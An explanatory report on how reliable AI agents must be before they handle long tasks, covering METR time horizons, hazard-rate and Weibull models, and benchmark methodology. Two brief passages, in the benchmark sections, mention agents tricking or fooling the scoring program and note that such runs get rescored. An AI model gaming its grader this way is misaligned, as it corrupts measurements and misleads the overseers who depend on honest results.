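# How reliable AI agents must be before they are trusted with long tasks

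## What reliability means when an agent is given a long task

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run programs, edit files, search the web and act on the results over many steps, without a person guiding each one. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers worked out how to measure it on earlier systems such as telephone exchanges and aircraft. It now matters for agents because people give them work that would take a skilled person days, and somebody has to decide when an agent fails rarely enough to do that work alone.

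Suppose a company wants to move its billing system from one database to another, a job that would take a skilled engineer 40 hours. It has an agent with a "50% time horizon" of 27 hours, which is about the longest of any public model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives horizons of up to 27 hours. The overseer is the person who decides whether the agent gets the job and who answers for the result. A run is one attempt by the agent at the job.

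By the classic definition in *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989), a failure occurs when the outputs of a run do not conform to the requirements. For an agent, the requirements have to cover conduct as well as output. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools among failures, so an otherwise flawless migration is a failure if the agent copied customer records to an outside server along the way.

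It is harder to classify an agent that stops halfway and reports that it cannot finish. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an agent detects that its reasoning lacks support and stops or escalates to a human. A benchmark that scores only finished work would count the same behaviour as a failure. Both definitions are defensible. An overseer who mainly fears a corrupted billing database will prefer the first, but one with a deadline on Friday may not. The overseer has to choose a definition before testing starts, because the same agent gets a different reliability figure under each.

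### Human hours and time horizons

Task length, such as the 40 hours in the example, means the time a skilled human needs, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. METR pays professionals to attempt each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task, and note that 29% of METR's tasks lack a usable measurement and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Measurements are even scarcer for long tasks. In the January 2026 version of its task collection, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. So "40 hours" will usually be a guess, and if the migration would really take a human 80 hours, the overseer is asking about reliability at the wrong task length.

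METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the material. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A database engineer who has looked after the billing system for years might need only 15 hours for the migration. If the overseer compares that engineer's estimate with the agent's 27-hour horizon, the job will wrongly seem comfortably within the agent's reach.

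These hours measure how long the work takes a human, not how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, but it does not report exact times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup. The agent might finish the migration overnight. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can work unattended for 27 hours, though people often read it that way.

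A large amount of work is not always a long task. METR, for example, treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The migration is a 40-hour task if each step depends on the results of earlier steps. If it splits into 40 separate table conversions that different people could do in parallel, the overseer should look up the agent's reliability on one-hour tasks and work out how often all 40 runs would succeed.

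METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), at a success rate of 50%. Nguyen and Fithian define it for any rate. Take some collection of tasks, and let $p(t)$ be the probability that the agent succeeds on a task from that collection whose length is $t$. Assume that $p(t)$ falls steadily as $t$ grows. The time horizon at success rate $q$ is then the length at which the curve passes through $q$:

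$$\mathrm{th}_q = p^{-1}(q)$$

For the agent in the example, $p(27\text{ hours}) = 0.5$. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, must be shorter than 27 hours, and its 99% horizon must be shorter still. The overseer can conclude that the agent's chance of completing the 40-hour migration is below one half, but can't estimate it more precisely, because one point doesn't determine the whole curve. Two agents could share a 50% horizon of 27 hours while one had a 99% horizon of several hours and the other of a few minutes.

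METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time humans on. Errors in the tasks would also matter more. If one task in a hundred had a broken scoring script, that alone would account for the full 1% of failures allowed.

The 50% figure also doesn't show whether the agent solves half of the 27-hour tasks every time or each of them half the time. METR says it is a mixture, with some tasks that an agent always solves, some that it never solves and some that it solves only sometimes. A second run of the migration is worth paying for if the agent succeeds at it about half the time, but not if it never does.

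### Capability, reliability and severity

Reliability is the probability that a run of a given kind and length of task ends without failure. Capability is whether the agent can do the task at all, and one success in ten runs is enough to show it. Capability is sometimes all an overseer needs. If there is an easy and complete check, as when a proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof, she can order ten runs and keep the one that passes. She needs reliability for the billing system because no such check exists there, and a rounding error might surface months later in a customer's complaint.

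Textbooks define reliability as the probability that a system runs for a given time without failing. Tian (2005), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, writes this as $R(t) = P(T \ge t)$, where $T$ is the time of the first failure. For agents, task length replaces time, but the definition doesn't fit perfectly because an agent can sometimes recover from its errors. It may introduce a bug early in a migration and fix it later, whereas a burned-out lamp stays out. Only errors that last to the end of the run, or that do harm before the agent can undo them, count as failures.

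Some authors use "reliability" more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all defined so that they do not depend on raw capability. To measure consistency of outcome, the paper takes the agent's success rate $\hat p$ over repeated runs of a task, computes $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, and averages over tasks. The score is 0 for a task that the agent solves half the time, and 1 for a task that it always solves or always fails. An agent that fails the migration every time is therefore perfectly consistent, though its reliability in the older, narrower sense used here is zero. Measuring consistency is still useful to an overseer, who can plan around an agent that fails on known tasks far more easily than around one that fails at random. But an agent can improve in one sense without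 improving in the other, so readers need to know which one an author means.

In neither sense does a success rate convey how bad the failures are. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk:

$$\text{risk} \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Suppose one agent fails in 10 out of 1,000 runs, and each failure takes five hours to repair, for a total of 50 hours. A second agent fails in only 1 out of 1,000 runs, but that failure wipes the customer database, which takes 5,000 hours to rebuild. The second agent creates 100 times as much repair work even though it fails a tenth as often.

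Even this product can mislead when a few rare events cause nearly all the harm, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score. Musa and Ackerman sort failures into severity classes, and each class can then have its own failure rate. The overseer could do the same, accepting a 5% chance that the migration goes wrong in a repairable way but demanding a far smaller chance that it destroys data.

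### Counting in nines

Engineers often express high reliability as a number of nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each further nine divides the number of failures by ten, which is easy to miss because success rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost alike. The table below shows the difference for someone who delegates 1,000 tasks a year.

| Reliability | Expected failures per year | Chance of a year with no failure |
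|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | practically none |
| 80% | 200 | practically none |
| 90% | 100 | practically none |
| 99% | 10 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 (one every ten years) | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 (one every hundred years) | 99% |

The last column assumes that runs fail independently of one another, which is optimistic. If a model update breaks something, many runs may fail in the same week, with long periods of few failures between such clusters. The middle column is correct either way, as long as the average reliability is right.

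If all 1,000 tasks were as long as the migration, they would take 40,000 human hours, or a year's work for about twenty people. At 50% reliability, the agent would get half of the tasks wrong, and someone would have to find out which ones. At 99%, it would get ten wrong, which is manageable if a reviewer can spot them but may be worse than it sounds if people have stopped checking.

In *New Paper*, their summary of the work on agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that autonomous operation in high-stakes settings calls for three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). They say that, in their judgement, each nine will be about as hard to gain as the one before. If they are right, getting an agent from 99% to 99.999% will take three more improvements, each about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

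### Reliable at what, and how sure

A reliability figure depends on the mix of work as well as on the agent. Musa and Ackerman use the term "operational profile" for the inputs a program receives in use and how often each occurs. For an agent, the profile is the mix of tasks and conditions it meets. Suppose a company's delegated tasks are 70% bug fixes, 20% migrations and 10% security work, and its agent succeeds on these 99.9%, 99% and 90% of the time. The agent's overall reliability is 98.7%, or about 13 failures per 1,000 tasks. If the mix shifts to 40%, 30% and 30% the next year, the same agent will fail about 33 times per 1,000 tasks.

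The 27-hour horizon reflects a particular profile of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are designed to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can score. A billing migration in a real company tends to involve undocumented quirks and details that a colleague has to explain, such as why a certain field is always blank. Briand (2010), in lecture slides on software reliability, says that statements about reliability in the field require testing under conditions similar to those in the field. Pan and colleagues add that the evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. After a change of model, prompt or tool, the affected parts need testing again.

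Suppose the overseer does all this, and the agent completes ten trial migrations, typical of the company's work, without a failure. The best single estimate of its reliability from this data is 100%, but that estimate doesn't account for luck. An agent with a true reliability of 90% would complete ten in a row about 35% of the time.

Certification is a different kind of claim, namely that reliability exceeds a stated threshold, with stated confidence. Musa and Ackerman give an example in which a tester is 95% confident that a program has at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 processor hours without failure, in an environment defined by its operational profile. The 95% describes the test procedure, meaning that if the program's true reliability were below the threshold, the test would wrongly pass it at most one time in twenty. Ten runs without failure are far too few to certify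 99% reliability, or even 90%, at that confidence level.

An overseer who knows that $p(27) = 0.5$ and is deciding whether to hand over 40 hours of work can draw on several sources. Mathematical models supply candidate shapes for the curve, which can be used to estimate the 99% horizon from the 50% one. Benchmark results show which shapes fit, at least for the benchmark's own mix of tasks. Experiments that repeat one task many times distinguish bad luck from inability, and experiments that lengthen a task while keeping its steps equally hard isolate the effect of length. If the developers are still repairing the agent, they can fit a growth model to its failure records to forecast how many failures remain. Failure-free tests can certify that the agent meets a threshold, but the number of runs needed rises steeply with each nine added to the threshold. Records from real use have the right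 operational profile, but they give a failure rate only if someone also counted the successful runs. The rules of aviation and other safety-critical fields help in setting the threshold, because they record how rare people have insisted that failures be when the consequences are grave, but they don't measure any agent's reliability.

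## Mathematical models of how success falls with task length

Researchers commonly use three shapes for $p(t)$, the curve of success against task length. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, their predictions nearly match for tasks of 27 to 40 hours but differ widely for very short tasks, where the 99% horizon lies.

### Independent steps and the half-life

Suppose the billing migration consists of $n$ steps and the agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$. Suppose also that the steps are independent of one another and that a single error anywhere spoils the job. The agent then completes the migration with probability

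$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^n$$

Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. To complete the same task 99% of the time, the agent could fail at no more than about one step in 2,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) inverts the formula to show that the success rate drops to $q$ after $\ln q / \ln p$ steps. Raising the per-step accuracy $p$ from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, although the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. The paper offers this only as an illustration, since it assumes that accuracy stays constant over the task and that the agent never corrects itself.

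Nobody knows how many steps a migration has, but the model doesn't need the number. Cut the work into short stretches of $\Delta$ hours of human time, and let the agent's chance of failing in each one be $\lambda\Delta$. A task of $t$ hours contains $t/\Delta$ stretches, and as they get shorter,

$$p(t) = (1-\lambda\Delta)^{t/\Delta} \;\to\; e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next hour of task length given no failure so far. It is the same in the first hour as in the fortieth. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for agents and compared it to radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ as the half-life. A half-life of 27 hours corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2.6% per hour. The agent completes half of all 27-hour tasks, a quarter of 54-hour tasks and an eighth of 81-hour tasks.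 Its horizon at any other success rate $q$ is

$$\mathrm{th}_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord also points out that under a constant hazard rate, the chance of completing all the work doesn't depend on how it is divided. The agent has a 36% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and the same chance of completing forty one-hour tasks in a row. Neither of the other two curves has this property.

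### Curves whose hazard rate changes

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for modelling how long machine parts last, adds one parameter:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}, \qquad \mathrm{th}_q = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

The scale $s$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds about 37% of the time. A better agent has a larger $s$, which stretches the curve to the right. The shape $k$ determines how the hazard rate changes with task length. When $k = 1$, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the half-life curve. The hazard rate rises with length when $k$ is above 1, as for a part that wears out, and falls when $k$ is below 1, as for a batch of parts in which the defective ones break early. At $k = 0.6$, each doubling of task length lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a hazard rate of about 5.8% per hour at one hour and 1.5%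 per hour at 27 hours.

METR uses the log-logistic curve for its time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took the idea from educational and psychological testing, where a student's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The agent takes the place of the student, and the logarithm of the human time stands in for difficulty. With the closed formula for the horizon that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions, the curve is

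$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad \mathrm{th}_q = T_{50}\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

$T_{50}$ is the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and the slope $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls around that length. Halving a task's length doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) if $\beta$ is 1, and quadruples them if $\beta$ is 2. The hazard rate falls as length increases if $\beta$ is 1 or less, but rises before falling if $\beta$ is above 1.

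METR calculates its 80% horizons from this same fitted curve, so a published 80% figure depends on the curve's assumed shape and isn't separate evidence for it. At a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

### Three answers for a 27-hour horizon

The table applies the three formulas to the agent with the 27-hour horizon, using a Weibull shape of 0.6. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* takes this typical value from Hamilton's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data.

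| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 1 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 97 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80% success but 17 times the shortest at 99%, where even the log-logistic and Weibull estimates differ by a factor of more than eleven. At 99.9%, the Weibull estimate is 1.8 seconds, in which a person could hardly read a request. If that estimate is right, no useful task is short enough for this agent to complete 99.9% of the time.

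The curves hardly differ on the 40-hour migration. The agent's chance of success is 36% with a constant hazard rate, 40% on the log-logistic curve and 42% on the Weibull curve. A tester would need hundreds of 40-hour tasks to tell the curves apart, and even then would know little about which one holds at 20 minutes.

The gap at 99% comes mostly from the difference in exponents. On short tasks, the chance of failure is close to $(t/T_{50})^{\beta}$ under the log-logistic curve and about 0.7 times $(t/T_{50})^{k}$ under the Weibull curve. With an exponent of 1, making a task ten times shorter makes failure ten times rarer. With an exponent of 0.6, it makes failure only about four times rarer, so each extra nine of reliability requires tasks about 46 times shorter. Curves from different families with the same exponent would give similar 99% horizons.

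Choosing a family of curves therefore still leaves the 99% horizon very uncertain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fits log-logistic curves to METR's data for leading models of 2025 and early 2026, with slopes from about 0.6 to 1.1. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, these slopes give 99% horizons from 50 seconds to 26 minutes.

The middle of the curve is known much better than its ends. METR drew the curve in about a dozen ways for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its data in March 2026. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. One variant capped the success rate at 99.5% even for the shortest tasks, on the reasoning that people also fail at trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. With such a cap and a slope of 1, the 99% horizon in the table would drop from 16 minutes to about 8, and there would be no 99.9%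 horizon.

Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, results on short tasks also affect its estimates for long ones. METR demonstrated this by replacing every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

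Human time may be a poor measure of difficulty in the range that matters here. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Two of the three 99% horizons in the table lie in that range. If success hardly changes between a 3-minute task and a 25-minute one, a small error in the measured success rate can move the 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other.

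### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A Weibull shape below 1 can arise even when an agent's risk of failure doesn't fall during any individual task, although the shape seems to imply that it does.

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard. Within each task its hazard rate is constant, with a half-life of 65 hours on the easy tasks and 13.5 hours on the hard ones. At a length of 27 hours, it completes 75% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. At 54 hours, it completes 56% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 31% overall. Someone who saw only the overall figures would expect a constant hazard rate to give 25% at 54 hours, and would take the 31% as a sign that the rate falls. The figure is above 25% because almost all the agent's successes at that length are on easy tasks, where its hazard rate was low from the start.

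Such differences in difficulty between tasks that take humans the same time are called task heterogeneity. Reliability engineers long ago found similar differences between aircraft. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) recounts that the statistician Proschan found that each plane in his data failed at a roughly constant rate, but the rate differed from plane to plane. When he pooled the data from all the planes, the failure rate appeared to fall over time. Barlow, Marshall and Proschan had proved that mixing different constant rates always produces this pattern.

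With only two groups the bend is mild, but a wider spread can reproduce the benchmark curves exactly. Let every task have a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, and let these rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, with a mean of $1/T_{50}$. The average success rate at length $t$ is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; T_{50}\, e^{-\lambda T_{50}}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + t/T_{50}}$$

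which is the log-logistic curve with slope 1. Zhao shows that some mixture of constant hazard rates yields any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. Given enough heterogeneity, even hazard rates that rise within every task can produce those curves. However precisely METR measured its curve, then, the curve alone could not show that the hazard falls within tasks, though repeated runs of the same tasks can help to decide the matter.

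If the overseer picks one task at random from the same collection, its chance of success is $p(t)$ whatever the cause of the bend, but the cause matters when she splits work up. On the log-logistic curve with slope 1, the agent succeeds at 96.4% of one-hour tasks. In the version of the migration that consists of 40 separate one-hour table conversions, all 40 would succeed only 23% of the time if the tables were unrelated tasks, each with its own difficulty. But tables in one billing system probably resemble one another. If they all share a single hazard rate, drawn from the distribution above, the chance that all 40 succeed is 40%, the same as for one 40-hour task. In that case she can also learn more from a trial, because a few successful conversions are evidence that the rest are easy too.

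### What the step model leaves out

The step model assumes that an agent never repairs its errors. If an agent errs at 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five errors, its effective failure rate drops to 1% per step, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Success still falls exponentially with task length, but with a longer half-life, because a fixed chance of repair keeps the failure rate constant from step to step.

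Repair changes the shape of the success curve when the chance of catching an error depends on how much work follows it. The agent may notice a wrong currency conversion from the second hour of the migration in the tenth, when the totals don't match, but an error in the last hour has no later step to expose it. If the agent eventually catches most of its errors, a longer task adds mainly errors that it will repair, so success on long tasks falls more slowly than the step model would predict from short ones. This pushes the shape parameter of the Weibull curve below 1.

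Something similar may explain the human results. Ord noticed that the people in METR's data succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would give about 6%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that the figures pool people of different ability, which could make success fall more slowly with task length even if people corrected no failures.

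Correlation between errors also makes success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. An agent may misread the billing schema in one run and get many steps wrong, then read it correctly in another and get every step right. If half of its runs have a step accuracy of 100% and the other half 90%, average accuracy is 95%. The chance of completing 20 steps is then 56%, rather than the 36% given by $p^n$, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway. When errors cluster in this way, $p^n$ is too pessimistic, although Alenezi calls it an upper bound in practice because errors are often correlated and can cascade.

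Success falls faster with task length than a constant hazard rate would imply if errors make later errors more likely, but only for an agent that could otherwise have recovered. In the strict step model, the first error already fails the run, so later errors make no difference. Where repair is possible, further mistakes give the agent more to fix and make it less likely to recover, and longer tasks leave more room for this to happen. Sinha and colleagues found that the more wrong answers they inserted into a model's record of its earlier work on a long sum, the less accurate the model became at later steps. Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't show this effect, which suggests that it matters less for current agents than for the models of a few years ago.

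Accuracy can also decline because the record of past work grows longer, even if that record contains no errors. This raises the hazard rate and pushes the Weibull shape parameter above 1. Sinha and colleagues saw such a decline mainly in smaller models. Mittal (2026) reports in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. However, the tasks were synthetic and most of the models were old. The averages also appear to include runs that had already failed, whereas a hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed. Because Mittal's agents rarely recovered from an error, accuracy averaged over all runs could have fallen even if the hazard rate was constant.

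## Benchmark results for tasks of different lengths

For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 implies 84 seconds. Finding out which is closer requires giving agents many tasks of known length and counting the successes. METR has published such counts since 2025, and most of the debate about the curve's shape has centered on METR's data.

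### From timed humans to a fitted curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them in 2025: 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. In a three-second task, the agent picks which of four file names is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In one eight-hour task, the agent must speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data by a factor of 30.

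Professionals then attempt the same tasks while being timed. The 2025 paper used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and on tasks of a minute or more, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

Next, the agent attempts every task several times. METR used about eight attempts per task in 2025 and has used six more recently. The agent works alone, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task yields a score, METR sets a pass mark at human level, which for the eight-hour research problems is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Giving up counts as a failure. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that half ended because the agent abandoned the task too early. Reviewers also look for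 runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and rescore them.

METR then fits a log-logistic curve to each agent's results and finds the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 variants therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the error, METR resamples the families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refits the curve each time.

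### Horizons from 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI's o3 had the longest 50% horizon in the 2025 paper, at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, but they doubled at almost the same pace.

Those horizons are now out of date, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has also changed. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours and an 80% horizon less than a tenth as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours at the 2025 ratios, but only 2.7 hours at a ratio of ten.

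During 2026, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best agents precisely. In January, METR re-estimated its newer models on an enlarged collection (228 tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count) and found the same doubling time since 2019 as before. But a month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents failed too few of its tasks to show clearly at what length they would fail half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. By May, METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

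In their November 2026 update, the source of the 27-hour figure, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and harder tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Because the tasks changed, comparing the 27 hours with February's figure of 12 hours doesn't give a valid growth rate.

The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. METR included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The billing migration includes both kinds of task. A program can check that no rows went missing, but someone has to judge which of two conflicting customer records is right.

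### Does the hazard rate stay constant?

Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's 2025 plots for six agents. These fitted some agents better than METR's curves did and others worse. Overall they fitted about as well with one parameter instead of two, which Ord argued favoured the simpler model. As a rough check, he also compared the 80% and 50% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used, which were 15 and 59 minutes. A constant hazard rate implies a ratio of 0.32, and he considered the observed ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise.

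Ord's model predicts that each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, which also implies how long an overseer would have to wait for reliable agents. Assuming that horizons double every seven months, he calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and that each further nine would take two more years. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR now reports, the same calculation gives about 22 months for 99% and one year for each further nine. At that pace, agents would complete 99% of 27-hour tasks from about September 2028.

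Ord called his result suggestive and asked for a proper statistical comparison. A reanalysis in January 2026 provided one, and Ord later took the Weibull shape of 0.6 from it. The shape was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. It was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord changed his view accordingly and titled his later essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

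A falling hazard rate makes high reliability harder to reach from a given 50% horizon, because more of the failures occur on short tasks. With a shape parameter of 0.6 and the 3.6-month doubling time, the wait for 99% reliability grows from 22 months to about three years, and each further nine takes about 20 months. Both calculations assume that progress continues at the same pace and that the curve keeps its shape. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, but it infers this from how similarly those two have grown.

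The evidence against a constant failure rate is fairly good, since every model's shape parameter fell on the same side of 1, but it doesn't establish that the Weibull curve is right. The Weibull curve fitted better than the log-logistic curve for seven language models and worse for seven. Such a comparison depends mostly on results near the middle of the curves, where the two are nearly identical.

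The human figure of 0.37 is only weak evidence that people recover from mistakes better than agents do, because the human curve combines results from people of different ability, while each agent's curve describes a single model.

### How modelling choices move the horizons

METR's standard method gives each agent its own slope. For METR, Barry (2026) tried giving all agents the same slope, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this better predicts results on tasks left out of the fit, on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons is the same for every agent. Much of the apparent difference between agents in this ratio may therefore be noise. An overseer choosing between two agents with equal 50% horizons shouldn't put much weight on one having a longer 80% horizon. The agents' true slopes may still differ, though, since with so few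 tasks a simpler model can predict better just because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Instead, they fitted a curve to the data, with the same shape for all agents, which produced the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. To test the result, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. On this model, agents needed much less improvement to raise their horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

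A current agent's 50% horizon is far beyond the flat stretch, but its 99% horizon is probably within or below it. Nguyen and Fithian also compared the two models across the full range of success rates, and theirs did better at almost every rate above about 40%. They note that the comparison is noisy at any single rate, so it is only weak evidence about where the 99% horizon is.

Their model also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and averages the agent's success rate across them. At high reliability, this average can be far below the success rate on a typical task. Suppose that an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on nine out of ten 20-minute tasks, and 70% of the time on the tenth. Its average is 96.9%, so 20 minutes is well beyond its 99% horizon, but almost all its failures come from the hardest tenth of the tasks. If the overseer can recognise those tasks in advance, she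 can give them to people and safely delegate the rest to the agent.

The human times used to measure task length add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how errors in METR's task lengths affect the time horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because tasks that many people fail are longer than the successful attempts suggest.

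A correction of that size would raise the agent's 50% horizon from 27 hours to between 35 and 40, about the length of the billing migration. This would help the overseer only if her 40-hour estimate for the migration already allowed for people who would have failed. Otherwise she would have to lengthen that estimate too.

The choice of people to time matters even more. When Kwa and colleagues tried agents on issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the regular maintainers. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Even at 5 times as long, a job that takes the company's billing engineer eight hours would count as a 40-hour task if it were timed with a contractor.

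### What it would take to measure a 99% horizon

Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at a 95% success rate. The current collection of 228 tasks isn't much better for this purpose. Dividing it into bands of length that each span a factor of four leaves only about 30 tasks per band on average. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass all 30 about one time in five, while an agent with a true rate of 99% would fail at least one about one time in four.

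About 300 tasks per band would be enough to tell those two agents apart, since one would fail about 15 tasks and the other about three. The estimated failure rates would still be rough, because three failures in 300 are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%.

The 300 tasks also have to be diverse. A tester could get 300 results by running 30 tasks ten times each, but suppose the agent fails one task every time and passes the rest every time. The agent then scores 97%, and the tester still can't tell whether tasks like the one it fails make up 3% of its work or 0.3%.

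Measuring a 99% horizon requires scoring errors well below 1%. If the scoring program wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct answers, the benchmark will record a failure rate of about 1% at the task length where the agent really fails 0.5% of the time, and the tester will mistake that length for the 99% horizon. The true horizon is twice as long if the hazard rate is constant, and about three times as long on a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6. Accepting wrong answers makes an agent look too reliable, for instance when it fools the scoring program and the reviewers miss it.

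### Comparing agents with people

Any fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for agents, because people fail at long tasks too. The log-logistic curve for METR's professionals puts their success rate at 50% on tasks of a little over an hour and a half, 80% on tasks of about 8 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about two seconds. The last figure is an extrapolation and seems implausibly short, but even on tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, people succeeded in only 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. An overseer who required agents to succeed at 40-hour tasks 99% of the time would be asking for far more than these professionals achieved.

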